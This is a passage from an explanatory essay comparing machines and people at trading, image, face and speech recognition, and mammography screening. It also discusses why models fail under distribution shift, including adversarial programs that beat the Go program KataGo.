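The programs did better than people in macro funds but no better at picking shares. Harvey has advised Man Group, an investment company that runs systematic funds, since 2005, so he wasn't a disinterested judge. People also choose the rules that systematic funds follow, and many of those rules take little intelligence to apply, such as buying whatever has been rising. The study is good evidence that investors had no reason to avoid systematic funds, but weak evidence about modern machine learning.

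Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, tested machine learning more directly. They trained an "AI analyst" on company reports, industry trends and economic data, and compared its predictions of share returns with those of professional stock analysts. The AI analyst beat most of them. It did best when there was more public information than a person could read. People did better when a forecast depended on knowledge of a particular business, such as when a company was in financial distress or much of its value lay in intangible assets like brands and patents.

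The researchers then gave the model the human analysts' forecasts as additional data. *From man versus machine to man plus machine* (IR Impact, 2023), which the researchers wrote themselves, reports that the combined model beat 57.8% of analysts' forecasts and outperformed the AI-only model in most years. The combined model also made far fewer extreme errors. Its advantage is modest, since a model no better than the typical analyst would score about 50%. The human baseline may also be low, because analysts often work for banks that want to stay on good terms with the companies they cover, and their published forecasts tend to be too optimistic.

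The result also does not mean that a person using AI will do better than the AI alone. In the combined model, people supplied forecasts and a machine weighted them. Hedge funds that mix people and automation more freely seem to have done less well. Such Science describes a study in which funds run by AI had the best average returns, and funds with a medium level of both automation and human involvement had the worst. But funds choose how much to automate, and those that chose a mixture may have differed in other ways.

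### Why skill is hard to prove

Investors often measure performance with the Sharpe ratio, named after the economist William Sharpe. It compares a fund's return with how much that return varies:

S = (average yearly return − return on a safe investment) / standard deviation of yearly returns

A fund that beats the safe return by 5 percentage points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.5. That is a respectable ratio, but the fund would still do worse than the safe investment in nearly one year out of three.

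To see whether such a record could be luck, statisticians divide the average by its own margin of uncertainty. The result is called a t-statistic, and researchers conventionally look for a value of about 2. The uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of years T, so

t = S × √T

For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and a t-statistic of 2,

T = (2 / 0.5)² = 16 years

Even after 16 years, a fund whose true Sharpe ratio is 0.5 has only about an even chance of reaching a t-statistic of 2, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance, because luck may make its record better or worse than its true ability. Contests in which language models trade for a few weeks are far too short to reveal an advantage of this size.

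Having many funds makes the problem worse. If none of the 9,137 funds in the hedge fund study had any skill, about 200 would still have a t-statistic above 2 by chance. Investors would hear more about those 200 than about the rest.

Traders who make many small bets can prove their skill much faster. Aquilina and colleagues quote Robert Mercer, a former head of the quantitative trading firm Renaissance Technologies, as saying that it was right 50.75% of the time and that this was enough to make billions. If wins and losses are equal in size and independent of each other, a t-statistic of 2 requires

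(1 / (2 × 0.0075))² × 4 ≈ 17,800 trades

A high-frequency firm may make that many trades in a day, so we can be much more confident that some machines are skilled at rapid trading than that any machine is skilled at choosing investments to hold for years.

### Why an edge shrinks and backtests flatter

An investor's skill can also lose its value after it has been proved. Suppose a program discovers that certain shares priced at £10.00 usually rise to £10.10 within a month. Its purchases push the price up to £10.02. When rivals find the same pattern and buy too, the price reaches £10.09 almost immediately, leaving little profit. In chess, by contrast, a good move stays good even when everyone knows it.

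Stale-price races are an extreme example. About a decade before Aquilina and colleagues wrote, traders measured them in thousandths of a second. By 2021 they measured them in millionths or even billionths, so a system that once won regularly would now always be late. Cao and colleagues likewise found that the AI analyst's lead narrowed as human analysts gained access to AI and to "alternative data" such as satellite images. It is hard to say whether machines trade better than people in general, because each side keeps adopting the other's methods.

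A backtest, which applies a strategy to past prices, avoids the wait of 16 years but tends to give flattering results. The main reason is that researchers can try many strategies and report the best. A single worthless strategy has about a 2.3% chance of a t-statistic above 2. If someone tests 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.977¹⁰⁰ ≈ 90%

Backtests also go wrong when they use data that weren't available at the time or leave out companies that later went bankrupt. They usually assume the strategy's own trades wouldn't have moved the price. The AI analyst's forecasts were also made for a period that had already passed, so they deserve less weight than forecasts published in advance.

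### When trading programs fail

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several per cent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, an event known as the flash crash. That September, the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, reported that a fund company had used an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

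High-frequency traders bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The selling program used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb, so this activity made it sell faster. If volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 20,000, a program following a 9% rule sells 1,800 a minute instead of 900, even if nobody new wants to buy. The program finished in about 20 minutes. In an earlier sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time, and the first 35,000 contracts took more than five hours to sell.

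The futures stopped falling after the exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading for five seconds. Some shares had meanwhile traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that they said had contributed to the crash, so the regulators' account may have been incomplete.

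Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of American shares, lost control of its trading software on 1 August 2012. The SEC found that a technician had installed new software on only seven of the firm's eight order-routing servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using years earlier, and the new system accidentally switched it on. That function no longer tracked whether an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, it made over four million trades in 45 minutes.

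Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second. Its systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the fault before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Staff then removed the new software from the seven working servers, which made the problem worse. Another company acquired Knight the following year.

Human traders have lost more than this. Nick Leeson lost £827 million and bankrupted Barings, a British bank, in 1995. But he hid his losses for more than two years, during which his managers had many chances to find them, while Knight's staff had 45 minutes.

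## Do machines recognise images, faces and speech better than people?

Machines now label photographs about as accurately as careful, trained people, match good photographs of faces better than most people, and transcribe clear recordings about as well as professionals. Unlike trading profits, recognition scores depend on someone first deciding what each picture shows or what each speaker said. The size of the gap between machines and people, and sometimes its direction, depends on who wrote these answers and which people took the test.

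### How a network learns to classify a picture

A convolutional neural network, the type behind most of the early results, passes small filters over a photograph's grid of brightness values. Each filter is a block of weights, often three by three. At each position, the network multiplies the weights by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results. If every row of a three-by-three filter is −1, 0, 1, the sum is zero on a plain wall. Where a dark area with brightness 10 lies to the left of a light one with brightness 200, the sum is 3 × (200 − 10) = 570, so this filter detects vertical edges. The next layer applies its own filters to these results and can detect combinations of edges, such as corners. Later layers respond to things like ears and wheels.

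The last layer gives each category i a score s(i), and the network turns the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^s(i) / Σ e^s(j)

If the scores for dog, wolf and cat are 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The penalty during training is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the correct category, so it is 0.41 if the picture shows a dog and 2.41 if it shows a cat. Training sets the filters' weights to reduce this penalty, so nobody designs the filters.

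### The ImageNet contest

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million photographs that online workers sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest that used 1,000 of the categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. They ranked programs by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label isn't among a program's five best guesses.

Allowing five guesses makes sense when a photograph contains several objects and only one counts as correct, but it also makes some distinctions trivial. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) points out that the contest has exactly five kinds of turtle, so a program that recognises a turtle can name all five.

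Most of the figures below come from *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook.

| Year | System | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Contest winner, without deep learning | 28.2% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | 16.4% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | 6.7% |
| 2015 | Microsoft's network, outside the contest | 4.94% |
| 2015 | ResNet | 3.57% |
| 2017 | SENet | 2.25% |

AlexNet's win in 2012 persuaded most researchers to switch to convolutional networks, and by 2014 all the top teams relied on them.

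### One annotator and the 5.1%

The usual human error rate given for this test, 5.1%, comes from one person. For *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014) built a web page that showed a test photograph beside a list of all 1,000 categories, with 13 example pictures for each. The annotator chose five categories. An untrained person did very badly, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed.

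The first annotator, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, therefore practised on 500 photographs before labelling 1,500 test photographs at about one a minute. He got 76 wrong. He writes that the job required learning a lot about dog breeds.

A second annotator practised on only 100 photographs, labelled 258, and had an error rate of 12.0%. Almost half of these mistakes happened because the annotator didn't notice the right category in the list.

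The date when machines overtook people depends on which of these figures one uses. The best programs of 2013 had already beaten the second annotator, with errors of under 12%. Russakovsky and colleagues also counted a photograph as correct if either annotator had got it right. This reduced the human error to 2.4% on the 204 photographs that both had labelled, and no contest winner beat that until 2017. This comparison favours people because it gives them ten guesses, but it also shows how much one person's mistakes differ from another's.

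### The 2015 claim

In *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015), He, Zhang and colleagues reported an error of 4.94%, which was, to their knowledge, the first result to surpass human performance on this test. *Introduction to Computer Vision* credits ResNet, but the same group at Microsoft developed that network later.

The lead over Karpathy was 0.16 percentage points. He made 76 mistakes in 1,500 photographs, so his score has a margin of error of about 1.1 points either way, and the two results were statistically indistinguishable. The 4.94% error rate came from combining six networks, and the best single network did worse than Karpathy, with an error rate of 5.71%.

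Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that their result did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general, and that machines still made obvious mistakes on everyday objects that people recognise easily. Their program got every photograph right in 113 categories but failed on 49% of the letter openers and 38% of the spotlights.

Russakovsky and colleagues had found a similar pattern in GoogLeNet's mistakes. About a fifth involved objects that looked small or thin in the picture, such as an ant on a stem, and Karpathy made no mistakes of that kind. A person can often infer a small object from its surroundings. People did worse with categories that differ only in details, which gave programs an advantage in a contest whose categories included about 120 breeds of dog.

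### Five trained labellers

Shankar and colleagues spent a year on a fairer comparison. They first reviewed every answer that 72 programs had given for about 40,000 photographs and recorded all the correct labels. About 18% of the photographs from the original test set had more than one correct label. One shows a wedding party in the foreground, but the only label that counted in the contest was "picket fence", for the fence in the background. Under the new scoring, a program or person got one guess and could name anything in the photograph.

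Five of the researchers then trained for the test. They wrote a 400-page guide to the categories and consulted a dog-show judge with 20 years' experience. Each labelled 2,000 photographs, which took a median of 36 hours. These are their results on the 1,000 that came from the original test set:

| | All categories | Objects only |
|---|---|---|
| Best program | 95.5% | 95.0% |
| Labeller A | 91.9% | 97.0% |
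| Labeller B | 94.7% | 98.3% |
| Labeller C | 96.2% | 99.1% |
| Labeller D | 95.7% | 98.8% |
| Labeller E | 97.3% | 98.8% |

The best program, from around 2020, was about as accurate overall as the better labellers. All five people beat it on the 590 categories of objects but did less well on animals. The ten photographs that all five got wrong each showed a dog or a monkey, while the 27 that all 72 programs got wrong included a cup and a nail. Every program did worse on a second set of photographs, which other researchers had collected by nearly the same method, but the people did not.

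Labellers A, B and C had seen the test photographs during the earlier review. Memory probably didn't help them much, because they waited six months to forget the photographs, and D and E, who had never seen them, did just as well. A bigger limitation is that all five labellers helped write the study and worked much harder than an ordinary person would.

Shankar and colleagues found that their labellers scored 3 to 9 percentage points higher than the programs of early 2015. So the famous claim was wrong if "human-level" means matching a trained, patient person under a fair scoring rule. But a program had equalled one trained person under the contest's own rules, and such programs could already tell apart dog breeds that most people can't. The best programs have since reached about 97% on this kind of scoring, the same as labeller E, according to *When does dough become a bagel?*, a study of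 their remaining errors. Nearly half of their supposed mistakes turned out to be correct answers, but about 40% were obviously wrong to a human reviewer.

### Wrong answers in the answer key

Estimates of how many ImageNet labels are wrong have risen with each more thorough check. Russakovsky and colleagues found about 0.3% in their sample of 1,500. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets*, used software to flag suspicious labels and people to check them, and estimated that at least 6% were wrong. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the whole 50,000-photograph validation set, which researchers normally use for testing, and found that about 12% of the labels were wrong. A third of the photographs had several correct labels, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 categories.

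Some labelling errors are too subtle for most people to spot. One photograph was labelled "Saharan horned viper", but the researchers traced it to a wildlife biologist in Utah and found that the snake was a sidewinder, an American species that looks almost identical.

Wrong labels can raise a program's score as well as lower it. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) compared old and corrected labels for 625 of ImageNet's categories. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet, scored 90% on both. But the published figures imply that, on the roughly 3,000 photographs where the original label was wrong and another category was right, EVA-02 gave the original wrong label about 61% of the time and a right one only about 28% of the time. ImageNet's organisers collected training and test labels in much the same way, so a network can learn the labellers'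 mistakes and earn points by repeating them. On the same photographs, GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, gave the wrong label and a right one about 38% of the time each.

### Can a machine beat the people who label its test?

When human labels define the right answers, a machine can at best match the labellers, because it loses a point whenever it is right and they are wrong. Yet a machine that learns from people can surpass them. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg showed in 1970 that a simple formula fitted to experts' judgements could be more accurate than the experts, because it keeps the pattern in their judgements and averages out their inconsistencies.

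*Are we done with ImageNet?* collected careful new labels for ImageNet images and found that some programs' predictions matched them more often than the original labels did.

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, proposed a way to prove that a program is better than its labellers when nobody knows the true answers. It starts from how often the labellers agree with each other. Suppose that when one labeller is right about an item, another is at least as likely as usual to be right about it. Two labellers who are both right must agree, so

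agreement ≥ (accuracy of the first) × (accuracy of the second)

and the labellers' average accuracy can't be higher than the square root of their average agreement. If pairs of labellers agree 81% of the time, their average accuracy is at most about √0.81 = 90%. The strict version of the formula also counts each labeller as agreeing with himself, which raises the limit to 92% for a group of five.

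Xu and colleagues then compare the program with the labellers' majority vote. They assume that when the vote is wrong, the program is more likely to give the true answer than any particular wrong one. If so, errors in the vote can only lower the program's score, so its true accuracy is at least as high as its score. A program that matches the vote 94% of the time must then be at least 94% accurate, which is above the labellers' limit of 92%.

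Xu and colleagues applied the method to two language tasks: judging the sentiment of a text and judging whether one sentence follows from another. They concluded that several programs were very probably better than the average labeller. The logic is sound, but it relies on a strong assumption about the program's mistakes. That assumption would fail for EVA-02 on ImageNet, where the program repeated wrong labels about twice as often as it corrected them. The average labeller is also easier to beat if some labellers are careless.

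Claims about reading had the same problem. By 2023 programs were well ahead of the human score on SQuAD, a test in which the reader finds the answer to a question in a passage. Declerck and colleagues explained that the first version of SQuAD took one worker's answer as the human attempt and marked it against other workers' answers, so a slight difference in the phrases two people underlined could count as a human error. On MultiRC, another reading test, people got 18% of yes-or-no judgements wrong, and nobody had recorded what they were paid. They found no good grounds for the claims of superhuman language understanding. Language models have improved so much since then that the scores they reviewed are now only of historical interest, but a badly measured human baseline would be just as misleading today.

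### Faces

The correct answers are more reliable for face matching, because passports, police records and visa files establish who is in a photograph. But early tests didn't measure face recognition alone. In 2014 Facebook's DeepFace program was right 97.35% of the time when judging whether two news photographs showed the same person, against 97.53% for people. In the 2009 study that produced the human figure, however, people still scored 94% with the faces blanked out, because they could often tell from hair, clothes and backgrounds.

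Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, compared algorithms with much more skilled people. They gave 20 difficult pairs of photographs to 184 people. The forensic examiners, who compare faces for courts and police, could use their usual tools and had three months. Everyone rated how confident they were that each pair showed the same person. The score is the chance that a pair showing one person gets a higher rating than a pair showing two people, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

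| | Median or single score |
|---|---|
| Forensic examiners | 0.93 |
| "Super-recognisers", people with a natural gift for faces | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |
| Program from 2015 | 0.68 |
| Program from 2016 | 0.76 |
| Best program from 2017 | 0.96 |

In two years the programs went from the level of students to slightly above the typical forensic examiner. The test was small, with only twenty pairs, and some examiners did better than the best program. When the researchers averaged an examiner's ratings with that program's, the typical combination made no errors, which was better than two examiners together. This was probably because the examiners and the program made different mistakes. The result is clearer evidence for combining people and machines than the trading studies provide.

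Most people who check faces for a living are not forensic examiners. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) found that Australian passport officers accepted 14% of photographs that showed a different person from the one in front of them.

No person can search a large database of faces. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the main public tests, reported in 2018 that the best program failed to rank the right person first in 0.2% of searches among 12 million people, down from about 4% in 2014. The best programs have since reduced this to around 0.1%. These tests mostly use police photographs, in which people face the camera in good light. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested an innocent man, Robert Williams, after a search wrongly matched a blurry image from a shop's security camera to his old driving-licence photograph.

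Error rates also differ between groups of people. In 2019 NIST published results for 189 programs (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3: Demographic Effects*). Many programs confused two different people 10 to 100 times more often if they were African or East Asian than if they were Eastern European. They also made this mistake more often with women than with men. Several programs from China did not have the higher error rate for East Asian faces, which suggests that the training photographs were at least partly responsible. The most accurate programs tended to have smaller differences between groups, but NIST's later results still show large differences for many products.

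A face recognition program that wrongly matches one pair in a million will produce about one false match when it searches a million strangers. If its rate for some group is 100 times higher, searching a million people from that group will produce about 100 false matches. People are also worse at telling apart faces from groups they seldom meet, but their mistakes differ from person to person, while a widely used program makes the same mistakes everywhere.

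### Speech

Researchers score transcription by word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If someone says "please call me back when you get home this evening" and the program writes "please call me when you got home this evening", it missed one word and changed another, so its error rate is 2/10, or 20%.

In October 2016, Microsoft announced that its program had reached "human parity" in transcribing recorded telephone calls. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) tested the program on two sets of calls. In Switchboard, strangers discuss a set topic, and in CallHome, friends and relatives talk about anything they like. To measure the human error rate, Microsoft sent the recordings to a transcription company, where one person typed each call and another corrected it.

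Five months later, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM published a different human baseline in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017). They had several professionals transcribe the same calls, added a further quality check, and reported the best result.

| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's program | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| People, as measured by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
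| IBM's program | 5.5% | 10.3% |
| People, as measured by IBM | 5.1% | 6.8% |

Neither program had matched people by IBM's measure, and on CallHome people made about a third fewer errors than the better program. The gap was probably smaller on Switchboard because the programs had been trained on recordings of 36 of its 40 test speakers. In August 2017 Microsoft announced an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard, equal to the human error rate IBM had measured on that test.

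Understanding speech in noise was long the standard example of a human advantage over machines. In *Speech recognition in adverse conditions by humans and machines*, Patman and Chodroff (2024) compared British listeners with several programs on speech in artificial noise, speech in pub noise, and speech from people wearing face masks. The listeners beat every program except the largest version of Whisper, a free program from OpenAI. That version did better than the listeners in every condition except pub noise, which includes other people talking.

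Speech recognition programs still do worse with some accents than others. In 2020, Koenecke, Nam and colleagues reported that programs from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft got 35% of words wrong on average for black American speakers and 19% for white ones (*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*). Those programs are now old, but Graham and Roll found in 2024 that Whisper still did better with American accents than with British or Australian ones, and better with native speakers than with non-native ones (*Evaluating OpenAI's Whisper ASR*).

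Word error rate also counts every wrong word equally. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found that about 1% of Whisper's transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that nobody had said. A human transcriber who mishears a word rarely invents a sentence. A program could therefore have a lower error rate than a human transcriber and still be a worse choice for medical records.

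### Breast screening

Hospitals can test image recognition in real use, where the correct answer may emerge only years later. In Sweden's MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two kinds of breast screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the other kind, a program first gave each mammogram a risk score. According to Lund University, the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and the program also marked suspicious areas for them.

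The main outcome was the number of interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and Josefsson, 2026) defines these as cancers that screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. This solves much of the answer-key problem, because doctors can still diagnose a cancer later if both the program and the radiologists missed it.

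HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) gives interval cancer rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 per 1,000 without it (about 93 women). The researchers set out to show that AI support was not much worse than standard screening, and the results met their criterion.

Some reports went further, such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, which said that AI reduced later diagnoses by 12%. That is the difference between the two rates, but with so few cases, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. There were even fewer aggressive interval cancers, so claims about those are even less certain.

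The evidence that AI helped to find more cancers at screening is stronger. Screening detected 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, an increase of 29%. Sensitivity is the share of all known cancers that screening caught:

with AI: 338 / (338 + 82) = 80.5%

without AI: 262 / (262 + 93) = 73.8%

epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that a difference this large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. It adds that specificity, the share of healthy women whom screening correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups, so the extra detections didn't come from calling back more healthy women. The AI group also needed 44% less reading by radiologists, according to ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

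Finding more cancers is not always a benefit. Screening caught 76 more in the AI group than in the comparison group, but only about 11 fewer appeared in the AI group over the following two years. Many of the others may have been slow-growing cancers that the next round of screening would have found in time, and some might never have caused harm. Longer follow-up could help show how many were of each kind.

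In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, predicted that programs would outperform radiologists within five years. MASAI compared radiologists who had a program's help with radiologists who didn't, and found that with the help, fewer radiologists could do at least as good a job. It didn't test Hinton's prediction, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram in both groups. In a news release quoted by AJMC, the lead author, Jessie Gommers, said the results could justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads and free them for other work, which might shorten patients' waiting times.

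## Why do machines that beat experts fail in unfamiliar conditions?

Machines fail in unfamiliar conditions mainly because training rewards any rule that gives right answers on the training examples, even if the rule fails elsewhere. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for a difference between the conditions in training and in use. For example, a racing drone can lose control when the lighting changes, and a face recognition program can match a blurry security-camera image to the wrong person.

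### How training picks up the wrong rule

Suppose someone trains a network to tell cows from other animals, with equal numbers of each. In the training photographs, 95% of the cows stand on grass, but only 5% of the other animals do. The rule "grass means cow" is then right 95% of the time. A test on more photographs from the same collection won't expose the problem, because the rule gets 95% there too. But if every cow in a new set is on a beach, the rule gets all the cows wrong, and its accuracy is

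0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 47.5%

which is slightly worse than guessing.

More generally, training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average penalty,

Σ p(x) × L(x)

where p(x) is how often example x occurs in the training data and L(x) is the penalty for the network's answer. In use, examples occur with different frequencies q(x), so the average penalty is Σ q(x) × L(x). If p(x) is almost zero for cows on beaches, even a huge penalty on them barely affects training. It matters a great deal to someone who photographs cows on beaches.

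In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call rules that pass ordinary tests but fail under new conditions "shortcuts". They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right, so a rule based on position fit the training data as well as one based on shape. The network did very well on similar pictures, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions and not the shapes.

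Geirhos and colleagues describe a program that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible on the scan, and used how common pneumonia was there to make its predictions.

### New photographs of the same things

Image recognition provides the best measurements of how much such problems matter. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) describes a new test, ImageNetV2, which the researchers built by following the original ImageNet procedure as closely as they could. They took 10,000 photographs from the same website and a similar period, and paid online workers to check them. The best program's first guess was right for 83% of the photographs in the original test and 72% in the new one.

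Chance can't explain this, because the margin of error was only about one percentage point. Another possibility is that years of competition had tuned the programs to the original test photographs. But newer programs would then have lost the most, and they actually lost slightly less. Recht and colleagues found that the scores fell close to a straight line:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

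"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" attributes the programs' lower scores on new photographs to those photographs being slightly harder. On a test built from only the easiest candidate photographs, the programs got almost exactly their original scores. The people in Shankar and colleagues' comparison did equally well on the original and new sets, so a change too small to trouble careful people lowered the programs' scores by about as much as five years of progress had raised them.

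Barbu and colleagues designed the *ObjectNet* test to randomize the background, the object's rotation and the camera's viewpoint. In its images, oranges and bananas lie on their sides in cluttered rooms. VentureBeat's *MIT and IBM's ObjectNet shows that AI struggles at object detection* reports that leading programs scored as high as 97% on ImageNet but only 50% to 55% on ObjectNet.

Part of that fall came from how the researchers ran the test. In *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), Ali Borji objected that they had given the programs whole scenes with several objects, when the task was to name one. According to *The Foes of Neural Network's Data Efficiency Among Unnecessary Input Dimensions* (2021), Borji found that the programs recovered much of the lost accuracy when they were shown only the object. His objection is fair, but programs used outside a laboratory also have to handle scenes with several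 objects.

### What has changed since 2019

Much of this gap has closed. The table gives first-guess accuracy, with ObjectNet scores for the 113 categories it shares with ImageNet.

| Program | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | 56.5% | 44.0% | – |
| Best program of 2018 | 82.9% | 72.2% | – |
| Perception Encoder, 2025 | 85.4% | 80.2% | 88.2% |
| TuringViT, 2026 | 83.9% | 78.0% | 81.1% |

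Based on the line from 2019, a program with Perception Encoder's ImageNet score would score 74.6% on ImageNetV2, but Perception Encoder scored 80.2%. Its ObjectNet score looks even better, but for that score it chose among only 113 categories, which is easier than choosing among 1,000. On all 313 ObjectNet categories, it scored 79.0%.

The main reason is probably the training data. *Perception Encoder* (2025), from Meta, describes training on 5.4 billion captioned pictures, thousands of times as many as the ImageNet contest supplied. A network that learns from captions across the web also has less chance to learn the quirks of one collection.

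*TuringViT* (2026), from the car maker Xpeng, shows more directly how data helped. Near the end of training a smaller version of the model, its developers added video clips, in which objects turn, move and change. The smaller model's ImageNet score barely changed, from 83.2% to 83.1%, but its ObjectNet score rose from 75.7% to 79.7%. Better captions and the removal of poor examples had also helped most on ObjectNet. These are the company's own figures, but they fit well with the explanation that training on varied viewpoints helps a model on ObjectNet, which tests recognition from varied viewpoints.

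Training a recognition program on upturned chairs is a good way to improve it. But the training makes upturned chairs familiar, so it doesn't show how the program would handle something that is still unfamiliar.

The newest general-purpose models still score lower on visual puzzles classed as "out-of-distribution" than on standard ones. *AdaLoop* (2026) uses 24 kinds of task, such as jigsaws, folding and counting points, in a standard set and an out-of-distribution set. GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard set and 80.6% on the other, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. None of the models was trained on the benchmark's own examples for this comparison, so the out-of-distribution set may just be harder. The drop is therefore weaker evidence of distribution shift than the ImageNet results.

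### Distorted pictures

People also do worse when pictures get harder to see. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 90 people with 52 networks on 17 kinds of altered picture, including sketches, silhouettes, and photographs with added noise or blur. The best networks matched or beat people's accuracy on most of them, and more training data helped more than a better design did. But the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second, so the study did not compare the networks with people looking carefully.

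Equal accuracy didn't mean equal mistakes. The researchers measured how often a person and a network were both right or both wrong about a picture, and corrected for agreement by chance:

consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If both are right 95% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of pictures. If they actually agree on 95%, the consistency is 0.045/0.095, or about 0.47. A value of 1 would mean they fail on exactly the same pictures. People's mistakes matched other people's much better than they matched the networks'. The networks mostly failed on the same pictures as each other, even when their designs and training differed.

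In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026) reanalysed these data. Of 65 kinds and levels of distortion, 58 significantly changed people's accuracy, and people did no better than chance on 11. So a low score on badly distorted pictures isn't necessarily a weakness specific to machines. But people often outperformed the networks on heavily blurred pictures, and no network's mistakes matched people's as closely as people's mistakes matched each other's.

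Protection against one kind of change may not help with another. Some networks in the 2021 study had been trained to resist tiny, deliberate alterations to a picture, but rotating the picture by 90 degrees cut their accuracy by 50%.

### Beating superhuman Go programs

A Go player can deliberately look for conditions unfamiliar to its opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. KataGo, like AlphaZero, learns by playing itself. The attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned whatever worked against that copy. Its training used less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

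KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from the kind of position the attack exploited. This worked against the original attacker, so the researchers trained the attacker further.

| KataGo version | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4,096 | 97.3% of 1,000 games |
| Original | 10 million | 72% of 50 games |
| Retrained, May 2023 | 32 | 0 of 50 games |
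| Retrained, against the improved attacker | 4,096 | 47% of 400 games |
| Retrained, against the improved attacker | 100,000 | 17.5% of 40 games |

The original KataGo was much stronger than any person in ordinary play when it searched 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, still didn't stop the attack. The retraining made the attack harder and increased the computation it required, and Wang and colleagues think much more retraining might make attacks impractical. Tom Tseng, one of those colleagues, and others later tested three more kinds of defence, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

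People can use the weakness too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and another of the researchers, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of his online games without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. The Financial Times reported in February 2023 that he had won 14 of 15 games. Other players have since repeated the method against several other strong programs.

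Ordinary amateurs easily beat the attacker. Yet by the Elo formula, a 97.3% score against KataGo would put it about 620 points above KataGo, far stronger than any person. A single rating can't describe these results, because the attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs and amateurs beat the attacker. Burden's hypothetical chess machine, which could defeat a champion but lose to an amateur, has a real counterpart in Go.

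Distribution shift probably explains much of this. KataGo's games against itself rarely contained the positions the attacker aims for, so training did little to correct its evaluation of them. In the games it lost, it usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the decisive capture, often until the move before it.

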